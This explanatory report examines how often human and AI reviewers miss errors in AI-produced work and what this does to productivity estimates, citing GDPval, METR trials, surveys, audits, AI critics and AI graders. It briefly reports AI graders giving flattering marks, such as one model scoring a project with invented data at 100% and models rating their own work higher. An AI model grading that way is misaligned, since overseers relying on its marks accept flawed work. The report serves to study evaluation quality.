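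Repeated attempts also harm quality most on hard tasks. If a model can't do a task at all, reviewers who catch 85% of flawed work will still accept 15% of its attempts. Someone who keeps retrying until a reviewer accepts the work will need about seven attempts on average and will always end up with a flawed deliverable. A sensible person would stop well before that, and limiting the number of attempts protects quality as well as time.

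### Review time is a choice

GDPval's formula uses a fixed review time of 109 minutes, but real reviewers decide how long to spend. The figure may well be too high for ordinary work. It comes from each grader's first look at a task, when they had to read an unfamiliar request and its reference files and compare at least two deliverables. A professional who already knows the task could be quicker.

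If review took half as long, GPT-5's speed-up would rise from 1.12-fold to 1.32-fold. Reviewers would still have to catch about 71% of flawed deliverables to save any time overall, down from 85%. Faster review is therefore worthwhile if it comes from knowing the task, and possibly even if reviewers miss a few more errors, but not if they read less and catch far fewer errors.

Lijo models this trade-off as a search in which each extra minute of checking finds fewer additional errors. Suppose an error that is present takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if it gets through. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total time should check until errors get through in only about 0.85% of deliverables:

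5 ÷ (600 − 10) ≈ 0.0085

If the model's error rate is below a certain threshold, the reviewer should skip the check. Above that threshold, a better model shortens the review but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through, because the reviewer checks less. This exact result depends on the assumed shape of the search and doesn't hold for the other shapes Lijo tries.

A more robust result is that overconfident reviewers appear at least as fast as those who judge the error rate accurately, and they let through at least as many errors. In the same example, when the true error rate is above about 8.5% and a reviewer thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, the recorded time per task falls by about 12 minutes, but the total time, including time lost later, rises by 33.5 minutes.

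Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, so the result is not direct evidence about people. The reviewer received short briefs with nine company figures each, and 30% of the briefs had a planted error. When told the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through in 40 briefs. When told that only 3% had errors, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 9 of the 40. By the times given in its instructions, the lighter checking saved 21 minutes per brief but added 135 minutes later. A study that timed only the review would have recorded the saving and left out the added time.

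### The human side of the comparison

The formula also biases the estimate against AI in some respects, because it includes no review time and no errors for the professional's own work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge both omissions. In many workplaces, a supervisor or the professional would check the human-made version too. If that check also took 109 minutes, a task would take 513 minutes without AI and about 426 with it, so the speed-up would be 1.20-fold instead of 1.12-fold.

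An employer can tolerate more AI errors when human work also contains errors, because only the extra time lost to errors from using AI reduces the saving. Lijo therefore proposes auditing the final deliverables from both ways of working and counting the difference. If 10% of the professional's deliverables have an unnoticed error that requires a full redo, GPT-5's accepted work could have such errors 38% of the time before the saving disappeared, compared with 28% if the professional's work had none. An employer could also use the audit to calculate the longest an average error could take to deal with before the saving disappeared. If AI saves 44 minutes per task and lets through five more errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only when the average error takes less than 880 minutes to deal with (44 ÷ 0.05). An employer can judge that limit more easily than an abstract speed-up.

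An average repair time for missed errors can still hide rare disasters, and Patwardhan and colleagues say that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, or about 1.8% of everything it produced. If the original graders rejected all of those because of the mistake, they would need to have caught about 95% of such mistakes to miss only one per 1,000 deliverables. If each missed mistake took 1,000 hours to fix, one per 1,000 deliverables would add an average of 60 minutes to every task, more than the 44 minutes that GPT-5 saves. With 80% of the work accepted, GPT-5 would save 210 minutes per task, which is enough to offset three such mistakes per 1,000 tasks but not four.

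## Do studies of real work count the errors nobody noticed?

Most productivity studies end before a missed error has had time to cause trouble. Suppose an analyst writes a report in six hours with AI instead of ten without it, but overlooks a mistake that a colleague later spends five hours fixing. The report took eleven hours of work in total, so using AI cost an hour. What a study would record depends on how it measures productivity:

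| Method | Result it would give |
| --- | --- |
| Ask the analyst | Whatever the analyst believes, probably a saving |
| Time the analyst until the report is finished | Four hours saved |
| Time the analyst and have someone grade the report blind | Four hours saved, with a lower grade only if the grader spots the mistake |
| Follow the report after acceptance | One hour lost, if the study counts the colleague's time |

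### Workers' own estimates

People can misjudge how much time AI saves them even when no missed error is involved. The clearest evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. In the study, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer when allowed to use AI.

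If a task took 100 minutes without AI, the programmers believed it took 80 with AI, but it took 119. They got this wrong even though they had recorded their own time on every task. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current AI. Workers may still misjudge how AI affects their speed, because they never see the same task done both with and without AI.

In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an unimportant dashboard. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public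 work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

Asking about value is an improvement, since a serious mistake makes a report worth less. But respondents can lower their estimates only for the mistakes they know about.

The 2026 Work AI Index has the same limit. Glean, a company that sells AI software to employers, surveyed 6,000 people in the US, UK and Australia who work mainly on computers. They said AI saved them 11 hours a week. They also spent 6.4 hours a week on what Glean calls "botsitting", according to The Context's *AI Didn't Remove the Work, It Swapped Doing for Watching* (2026). Botsitting includes giving the AI background information as well as supervising and correcting it, so the 6.4 hours include more than review time.

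The net saving is 4.6 hours, but only if workers hadn't already subtracted botsitting time when they estimated the 11 hours. Three quarters of respondents felt more productive, yet only 13% said their company performed better. Cleaning up after AI could explain part of that gap, but a company's performance also depends on many things that faster work doesn't change. Glean says a lack of context reduces the gains, but it has a commercial interest in that explanation because it sells a platform for using AI across a company.

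Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* points out that employers can count the time AI saves but see much less of the time their staff spend correcting its output and cleaning up later. A survey might pick up some of this work. For example, an analyst might report saving four hours with AI, and a colleague who had to fix a mistake in the output might report five hours of "botsitting", if they knew the mistake came from an AI. If nobody had found the mistake yet, neither answer would include it.

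### Timed experiments

Timing people removes the need to trust their impressions, but someone still has to decide when a task is finished. In METR's 2025 trial, a programmer submitted a change to the project, another developer usually reviewed it, and the programmer made any corrections before it became part of the code. The researchers counted the programmer's time before and after the review, but not the reviewer's time. An error in the submitted change therefore added to the measured time only if the reviewer caught it.

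Programmers spent an average of 15 minutes on corrections after review when they could use AI and 9 minutes when they couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Becker and colleagues also say that accepted changes rarely contain mistakes in these projects, which have very high standards. That claim is more believable because three quarters of the programmers said they read every line of code the AI wrote. But "rarely" may be too strong. When maintainers of other well-known projects re-examined human-written changes that had already passed review, they rejected about a third, though often because they wanted small improvements.

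Missed errors are unlikely to overturn the 2025 result. AI made the programmers slower, so it could have saved time overall only if the AI-assisted changes caused fewer problems later than changes made without AI. Missed errors matter more when an experiment finds a modest time saving, as METR's next one did.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on this follow-up, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. The ten programmers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect.

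If the 18% is right, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 82 with it. But if AI also led to five more missed errors per 100 tasks, and each took five hours to fix, fixing them would add an average of 15 minutes per task and reduce the saving from 18 minutes to 3.

The follow-up may also have understated the benefit of AI. METR (2026) considers its data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The study therefore probably left out the people and tasks that benefited most, and METR believes that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than they had a year earlier. But some participants also said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. The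 measured times don't distinguish between working faster and testing less.

One solution is to give everyone the same task and measure the result directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those who used Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

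Running time measures the program's speed without anyone having to judge it, so a persuasive but useless change doesn't improve the result. But running time alone wouldn't reveal a shortcut that sped up the program while making the trained model worse, so this kind of task also needs a check on the program's output. The experiment compares two AI models with each other and doesn't estimate how much time either would save someone who had been working without AI.

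### Blind grading

Experiments that grade the finished work can detect when people go faster by doing a worse job, as long as the graders notice the drop in quality. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) timed law students on realistic legal tasks and graded the results blind. Access to GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. A later trial by Schwarcz and others (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity*, 2025) tested newer tools, including one that draws on legal sources, and found significant improvements in quality.

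In October 2026, David Autor, an economist at MIT, and six Google employees published a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms that do patent work for Google. Two thirds of the lawyers were given an AI drafting tool. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, reports that Google developed the tool, ran the study and paid its direct costs. Patent attorneys at an independent firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI.

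Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that access to AI raised drafting scores by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. The smaller gain would move a typical lawyer up about ten places in a ranking of 100. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole experiment, but the dropouts probably don't explain the result, because the two groups completed the 90-day draft at similar rates. According to a Korean summary of the paper, Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, 67 of the 90 lawyers with AI (74%) and 31 of the 43 without it (72%) completed that draft.

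Each draft went to two of six graders, who scored it from 1 to 5 on enforceability, technical accuracy, strategic ambiguity (whether the claims are broad and flexible enough), completeness and clarity. The two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.59. Random disagreement makes the gain look smaller because it widens the spread of scores, and the gain is measured in units of that spread. If the researchers averaged the two scores, a gain of 0.38 would be about 0.44 to 0.48 without this noise. The correlation doesn't measure errors that both graders missed.

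The graders could have found many of the errors that matter in a patent. A patent's claims define what it protects, and an experienced attorney reading a draft can spot a word, such as "essential", that could needlessly narrow that protection. The lawyers worked from an inventor's notes and drawings, so a grader with the same material could also check whether a draft described the invention correctly.

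Other errors appear only when someone tries to defeat the patent. An examiner may find an earlier invention that the inventor's notes don't mention. Years later, a competitor's lawyers may find an ambiguous phrase and persuade a court to read it narrowly. The inventions in this experiment were fictional, so no examiner or court will test the drafts. The enforceability scores are therefore expert predictions that nobody can compare with an outcome.

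Examination isn't a complete test of real patents either. Stanford (2025) describes a proposal to extend the nine-month limit for challenging how well a patent discloses its invention, so that people could still address problems the examiner missed.

It isn't clear which way errors the graders missed would bias the result. If the tool produced polished drafts with hidden weaknesses, the measured gain is too high. But the tool could also search a document for inconsistencies, and if it removed some that the graders would never have noticed, the measured gain is too low.

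The experiment's registered plan, Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, included a second part that would have come closer to answering this. Google's own patent lawyers were to grade drafts of real applications without knowing who had used AI, and the researchers would count the rounds of review each draft needed. That count would show how much correction a draft needed after its author considered it ready, but would not include errors found after filing.

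At the end of the three months, the researchers also had the lawyers correct a fictional patent draft full of errors, without using AI. Among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, those who had been using AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Less experienced lawyers showed no average gain, but only 24 of them took the test, including just seven from the group without AI. The less experienced lawyers wrote better drafts with the tool, but there is no sign that it made them better at finding the errors that remained.

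### Time spent checking

News reports have used the term "verification burden" for the time and effort people spend checking an AI's work. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, who argues that people usually know when something they are writing is good enough, but not when they have checked something enough.

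This account explains convincingly why checking is hard, but its evidence for the burden of checking is the nature of the task. According to Wilkins's headline, errors are erasing any productivity gains from AI. To support that, researchers would have to measure how long people spend checking and compare the total with the time the same work takes without AI, but the article gives no such measurement.

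A 2026 study of patient messages came closer to measuring the burden of editing AI drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes how the university's researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. They compared AI-drafted replies with physicians' replies to see how much editing the drafts would need. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that the drug might require a change of diet, and a physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

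The researchers measured the amount of editing and inferred its effect on physicians' time, but they plan to study the actual time later. The inferred and actual times could differ a lot, since a physician might delete three irrelevant paragraphs in seconds but need several minutes to decide on a single question about pregnancy. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content, but neither figure is based on timing physicians.

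Missed errors would make AI drafts look better if quality were measured by how much people edit them. In Biro's experiment, more than a third of physicians sent the flawed drafts without changing a word. Each of those drafts would count as perfect if it were judged against the physician's final reply. If a hospital tracked only how much its staff edited, a drop in editing could mean that the drafts were getting better or that physicians had stopped reading them closely.

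### AI companies' figures

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has surveyed its own staff about how much AI helps them. METR notes in its survey report that the surveys published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and that the one for Claude Mythos was a Slack poll of 130 people. METR also suspects that the staff overestimated their gains by considering how long their current tasks would have taken by hand, including those they would never have attempted without AI.

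In an estimate of this kind, one engineer may subtract the hour they spent reviewing the AI's code, while another may consider only how quickly the AI produced it. Unless the question specifies whether to subtract review time, an average of their answers mixes the two methods. It also leaves out the hour a colleague spends next month on a bug that neither engineer noticed.

METR, an outside reviewer, looked at results instead, spending 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

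This approach accounts for some missed errors. If AI-written code had ruined many experiments, Anthropic's models would have improved more slowly, whether or not anyone had traced the cause. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, a range too wide to show the effect of a few extra errors. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate would not include a fault that doesn't affect scores on those tasks, such as a security hole in an internal tool.

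Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning either. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic says the redactions protect information that could help its competitors.

### What happens after the work is accepted

Records of later work could reveal errors that the original worker missed. The largest study of this kind, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), covers software. Chen and Stratton analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task records and calendar entries. They used differences in when firms adopted AI tools to separate the tools' effect from general trends.

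AI made programmers more productive at writing code, but the amount of finished software didn't increase as much. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A study that timed only the programmers would not have measured any of this. But these are mostly problems that reviewers caught, and they don't show how many errors reviewers missed. The extra revisions could mean that the code was worse, that the changes were larger or that reviewers had become more suspicious of AI.

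Automatic checks show a similar pattern. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, cites an analysis of 28 million automated workflows by CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing software. Activity rose by 59%, but for the median team, activity on the main version of the code fell by 7%. The share of builds that succeeded, meaning the software could be assembled and passed its tests, fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. The figures cover all code, so they can't show how much of the decline comes from AI. The tests also find only the faults that somebody wrote a test for.

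Even a study that lasts months can't count missed errors unless it tracks the work as well as the workers. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe et al., 2025) reports a six-month experiment with 7,137 workers at many companies, half of whom received an AI tool for email, documents and meetings. Six months was long enough for some missed errors to surface, but the experiment measured how people spent their time. An afternoon spent correcting a colleague's AI-written document would look like any other afternoon of editing.

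No published study appears to have compared work done with and without AI by counting the errors that came to light in the months after it was accepted. Such a study would be difficult partly because errors can take a long time to surface. If half of all missed errors came to light within a year, and each remaining error was equally likely to surface in any given month, only about 16% would surface during a three-month study. Some errors never surface. For example, if an error in a sales forecast leaves a shop short of stock, the manager may blame the weather.

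Researchers can avoid the wait by auditing a random sample of finished work from both groups, much as Lijo suggests. The auditors should have more time than the original reviewers and not know which work involved AI. Auditing is the only design here that can detect errors nobody has noticed yet. Self-reports and timing can't reveal them, and ordinary blind grading finds only those that graders catch in the time they have. An audit doesn't show how much time each error will waste, so researchers would still need to follow some of the flawed work to estimate that.

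Such an audit would have to be large. Suppose 10% of accepted work done with AI has a serious error, against 5% of work done without it. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, researchers would need to audit about 430 deliverables from each group. If the auditors themselves caught only half of the errors, they would need about 900 from each. For comparison, METR's first trial had 246 tasks in total.

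## What raises the share of errors that are caught?

Giving graders more time helps only if they spend it on the right checks. The *BMJ*'s reviewers weren't rushed and still missed most of the major errors. Tracing one figure in the retailer's 60-figure forecast takes four minutes, so a grader who spends an extra half hour tracing figures at random has about a one in eight chance of checking the base-year figure that is wrong. But if only eight of the figures come from outside the forecast and the rest follow from them, the grader can trace all eight, including the wrong one, in 32 minutes.

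Whoever designs the grading task can direct this time by asking for separate checks instead of one overall verdict. A grader can rank two forecasts without opening the accounts, but has to open them to write down the source of each starting figure. Asking for separate scores is probably not enough, because evaluators can let an answer's length and detail influence their score for correctness. A source page or a recalculated total is harder to supply without doing the check. But like a rubric, a list of checks covers only the errors its designer thought of, and graders may stop looking for others once they finish it.

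Little direct evidence shows how much separate checks help people catch errors. The best measurements come from AI reviewers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) replaced a one-sentence request for a review with long instructions for each kind of check. Catch rates rose by 1 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model and the field.

Graders who have done the task know what a complete answer contains, which should help them notice omissions. Five of the six physicians who had already written up the same patients removed the invented splint from the AI's discharge note. But EduPanel's raters had scored every video themselves and still caught only 44% of the planted errors. By GDPval's average times, doing each task and then reviewing the AI's version would also take a grader nearly five times as long as reviewing alone.

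A benchmark like GDPval could avoid most of that cost, because it already pays a professional to do each task, and that person could check the AI's deliverables for errors. They couldn't also judge the blind comparison, because they would recognise their own work. They might mark down a sound approach because it differs from theirs.

### Warning graders about AI errors

Warnings are much cheaper. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested them in three experiments with laypeople, using the tissue-sample task from their earlier study. A simulated AI again gave wrong suggestions for ten of the 60 images. The table gives the share of those ten that participants also got wrong:

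| Participants | Warning | Wrong with the warning | Wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 175 students | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| The same experiment | 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 198 people online | AI systems can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% |
| 243 people online | The same general warning | 32% | 35% |

In the first experiment, the difference between stating the error rate and stating the accuracy was not statistically significant, though the results seem to favour stating the error rate, and Vicente and Matute recommend it. In the second, a general warning had a clear benefit. The third experiment repeated the second with the same warning, but the warning had no significant effect while the AI was making suggestions.

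In the third experiment, a group who saw no suggestions got 4% of the same images wrong. The AI's bad suggestions therefore added 31 percentage points to the error rate, and the warning removed about three of those points.

In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants who saw suggestions said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. So participants who followed the bad advice didn't do so because they thought the AI was always right, and knowing roughly how often an AI is wrong isn't enough to work out which suggestions to reject.

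Afterwards, participants classified 25 more images without the AI. On images like those the AI had got wrong, the error rate was 15% for people who had received the warning, 24% for those who had seen suggestions without the warning, and 6% for those who had never seen suggestions. The difference between 15% and 24% was not statistically significant, though Vicente and Matute may be right to conclude that the warning reduced the AI's lasting influence.

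A warning takes almost no effort to add, and in the first experiment it didn't make people reject more of the AI's correct suggestions, but it is too weak to be the only safeguard. The 4% error rate suggests people do better if they reach their own answer before seeing the AI's. This is practical for classifying an image, but rarely for a report that takes seven hours.

### Planting errors in routine grading

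An employer has to measure the catch rate to know whether any of these changes is working. One way is to plant errors in some of the deliverables graders ordinarily grade, without telling them which ones. Staff then check whether the graders reported the errors, and remove the altered deliverables before they reach a client.

Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 deliverables in three months, and 50 have a planted error. If the reviewers catch 22 of the 50, their estimated catch rate is 44%. Suppose they also find real errors in 66 of the other 950 deliverables. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, about 150 deliverables had one (66 ÷ 0.44), and the reviewers missed about 84. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 30% and 58%, so the reviewers could have missed between about 48 and 154. Repeating the exercise every three months would narrow that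 range and might reveal whether reviewers are becoming less careful.

Grading 50 extra deliverables takes about 91 hours at GDPval's average review time, and someone also has to create the errors, which can be difficult. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, but the first set was so easy to find that the models caught nearly all of them. To make the errors harder to find, Litvak deleted information as well as inserting mistakes.

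Employers can also test graders on real errors that experts have already found. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and an invented language, with notes on what is wrong in each. With such notes, an employer can check that a grader has identified the real flaw before counting the error as caught.

Planting errors may also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so adding some could make graders more alert and raise their catch rate, which might fall again when the planting stops. The estimate can also become outdated if the AI improves and its remaining errors become subtler. If the planted errors stay the same, graders could keep catching 44% of them but a shrinking share of the real ones.

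### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that lists possible faults in a piece of work for someone to check. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022), described by Recchia and colleagues, people who saw an AI's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided.

At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained models to write comments on code, using human judgements of the comments as the training signal. On code with errors that an AI had made naturally, people preferred the models' criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more errors than contractors paid to review the code.

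In one example OpenAI published, a program was supposed to open files only from a safe folder. The code checked whether a file's path began with that folder's name, so a file in another folder whose name began the same way could also pass. The model CriticGPT pointed this out and suggested a safer check. A reviewer could easily miss this fault because the code works for most files.

The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. This is direct evidence that graders had missed errors, but the count doesn't give a catch rate.

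The critics also invented faults, which waste reviewers' time and can lead them to "correct" something that was right. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many faults as the critic did alone but reported fewer invented ones, so they helped mainly by filtering the critic's list. These models are now several generations old, but people still need to filter what newer critics produce.

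### Newer tests with planted errors

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems, some of which were the same model at different settings. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without it, readers can't rule out that the authors tried several analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

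The results don't include false alarms, so it's hard to say how useful these reviews would be. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error may have identified real problems in the original papers, and others may have been wrong. At two minutes per comment, a person would need about 1.7 hours to check one paper's list, roughly as long as the *BMJ*'s reviewers spent on a whole review. All 11 systems together made about 364 comments per paper, including duplicates, which would take about 12 hours to check.

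GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, while Refine.ink, a commercial service that caught 57 errors, cost about $50. But Refine.ink caught more of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did, so it could be worth the price for an important paper.

Zubeldia and colleagues also counted false alarms in a larger test from November 2026. They had AI models plant 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors were in citations, numbers, mathematics or the general text, and ranged from subtle to blatant. The table shows how the instructions affected the share caught. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, used Claude Opus 4.7 in this test.

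| Reviewer | Astrophysics, one-sentence request | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, one-sentence request | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |
| Claude Code | 29% | 61% | 34% | 73% |

With the one-sentence request, Claude Code read the astrophysics papers and replied without running any checks. With detailed instructions, it wrote programs to test the figures and caught 91% of the numerical errors. It could also have downloaded the cited papers but didn't, and it caught only 27% of the citation errors.

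The researchers' own system, Skepthical, must open the cited paper to check any claim that depends on it. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, well ahead of the other systems. In machine learning it caught 53%, no better than several systems that didn't have to open the papers, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature. Requiring a check seems to help most when the reviewer can't rely on prior knowledge.

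The strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the errors the researchers classed as subtle. That category included trivial mistakes such as typos, so these figures don't measure how often the systems would catch a subtle error that matters to a client.

To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues gave the reviewers copies of the papers without planted errors. For most systems, less than 10% of the complaints were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These percentages are shares of complaints, not false alarm rates. AI models decided which complaints were false and which planted errors the reviewers had caught. A person checked the decisions about planted errors for only one paper.

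### When an AI gives the mark

An AI grader that gives only a mark is riskier than a critic, because nobody may look at what it found. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, tested this in November 2026 by planting seven faults, one at a time, in copies of a project that had scored well. The project analysed earthquake data. Seven AI models graded each copy three times using a detailed rubric:

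| Fault | Average mark |
| --- | --- |
| None | 95% |
| Invented data, described as downloaded | 14% |
| A latitude adjustment missing from the analysis but still claimed in the paper | 90% |
| Wrong headline result | 92% |
| Software tests that check nothing | 92% |
| Wrong data source named | 93% |
| A causal question, but an analysis that shows only an association | 93% |
| Broken reference to a table | 95% |

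Only the invented data lowered the mark substantially. The rubric gives zero to any project whose paper uses invented data. Six of the seven models applied that rule, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the project 100%.

The other marks don't show how often the models noticed the faults. The results section is worth only ten of the rubric's 108 points, so a model could notice a false headline and deduct very little. GPT-6 Sol lowered its mark by 15 percentage points for the missing adjustment, so it probably noticed that fault, but Claude Opus 5.5 gave the project with the false headline the same mark as the original. An employer who accepted all work marked above 85% would still have accepted six of the seven faulty copies. Making serious faults an automatic fail, as the rubric did for invented data, would help if the grader recognises them.

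The models also graded their own projects about nine points higher, on average, than other models graded them. This wasn't true of the strongest models, but an employer would still be safer using a different model to check the work.

Gonzalez and colleagues found a related problem with mathematical proofs in QEDBench. The best of their seven AI judges, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 74% of the proofs, close to the experts' 68%. But it passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed. This made little difference to its overall pass rate because it also failed about 9% of the proofs that the experts had passed (calculated from the published figures). The most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 75% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

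AI judges often gave proofs partial credit for a persuasive structure when experts penalised a missing assumption or a break in the logic. Gonzalez and colleagues tried a stricter rubric with GPT-5.2 Pro, but its scores didn't match the experts' any better. Two of the weaker judges also tended to give slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

Google DeepMind's results seem much better. For *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and used it to score 14 AI models on two sets of 30 competition-style problems. The grader's average scores for the models correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on the easier set and 0.93 on the harder one. The researchers also say that the grader may detect details that human graders overlook.

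But those correlations compare averages over 30 proofs. If a grader's mark on each proof is typically off by three points out of seven, and the mistakes are random, its average over 30 proofs will be off by only about half a point (3 ÷ √30). DeepMind's grader also had a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. When Luong and colleagues gave models single proofs without that help, the best model put only 54% in the correct one of four categories. DeepMind's grader also missed some high-level errors in logic and was too harsh on some unusual but correct solutions. It can therefore rank AI models well and still be unreliable on a particular proof, and the researchers recommend using it alongside human checks.

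### When a second checker helps

A second checker helps most if the two tend to miss different errors. Two checkers who each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84% if they miss errors independently, but still only 60% if they miss exactly the same ones. When Litvak ran the same AI models three times, the repeats found no further errors, whereas combining different systems raised the total from 71 to 93.

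Different systems missed many of the same errors, and all 11 missed the same seven of the 100. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all 11 missing a particular error would have been about one in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have caught every error. People also miss some of the same errors as each other, so adding a different kind of checker may work better than adding another of the same kind. In EduPanel, for example, the AI flagged the biology mistake that all 12 human raters had accepted.

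The method that ecologists use to count wild animals can also estimate how many errors remain in a single report. If one reviewer finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors, which leaves about five. Unlike planting errors, this method uses the real errors in the work.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the report also has 20 omissions that neither reviewer would notice. The estimate would still be 30, but the true number would be 50. The estimate is also too low, to a lesser degree, whenever some errors are harder to see than others.

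The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on the figures and the other on the argument, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly all of them. If they shared only three, the formula would give 100 errors. Having reviewers check different things may therefore catch more errors but make this estimate useless. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If three of the first reviewer's 20 reported errors and two of the second's 15 were false, and all the shared ones were real, the estimate should be about 22 instead of 30 (17 × 13 ÷ 10).

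Litvak considers correcting error counts by type, because some types are harder to find. If reviewers catch only 10% of one type of planted error, there are probably about ten times as many real errors of that type as they report. This could help with errors that reviewers sometimes catch, but not with those they never catch, because there would be no reported errors to multiply. Planting a few omissions would at least show whether reviewers miss that type entirely.

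### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics and some programming, a computer can check every step of an argument. The author writes the claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. The program therefore rejects a false step, even one that would persuade a tired or rushed reader. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that such systems guarantee correctness, but say the cost of preparing the material limits the size of a benchmark.

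A proof guarantees the claim as written, which may not be the claim that somebody wanted to prove. Suppose a client wants a program that sorts a list of numbers. A developer writes the requirement as "the numbers in the output are in increasing order" and proves that the program always meets it. A program that always returns an empty list would also meet it, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The proof would be correct even though the program is useless, because the developer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

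So someone still has to compare the formal claim with what the client wanted. That is usually much quicker than checking the whole proof, since a claim of a few lines can have a proof of thousands. But the mistake in this example is an omission, and reviewers often find omissions hard to notice.

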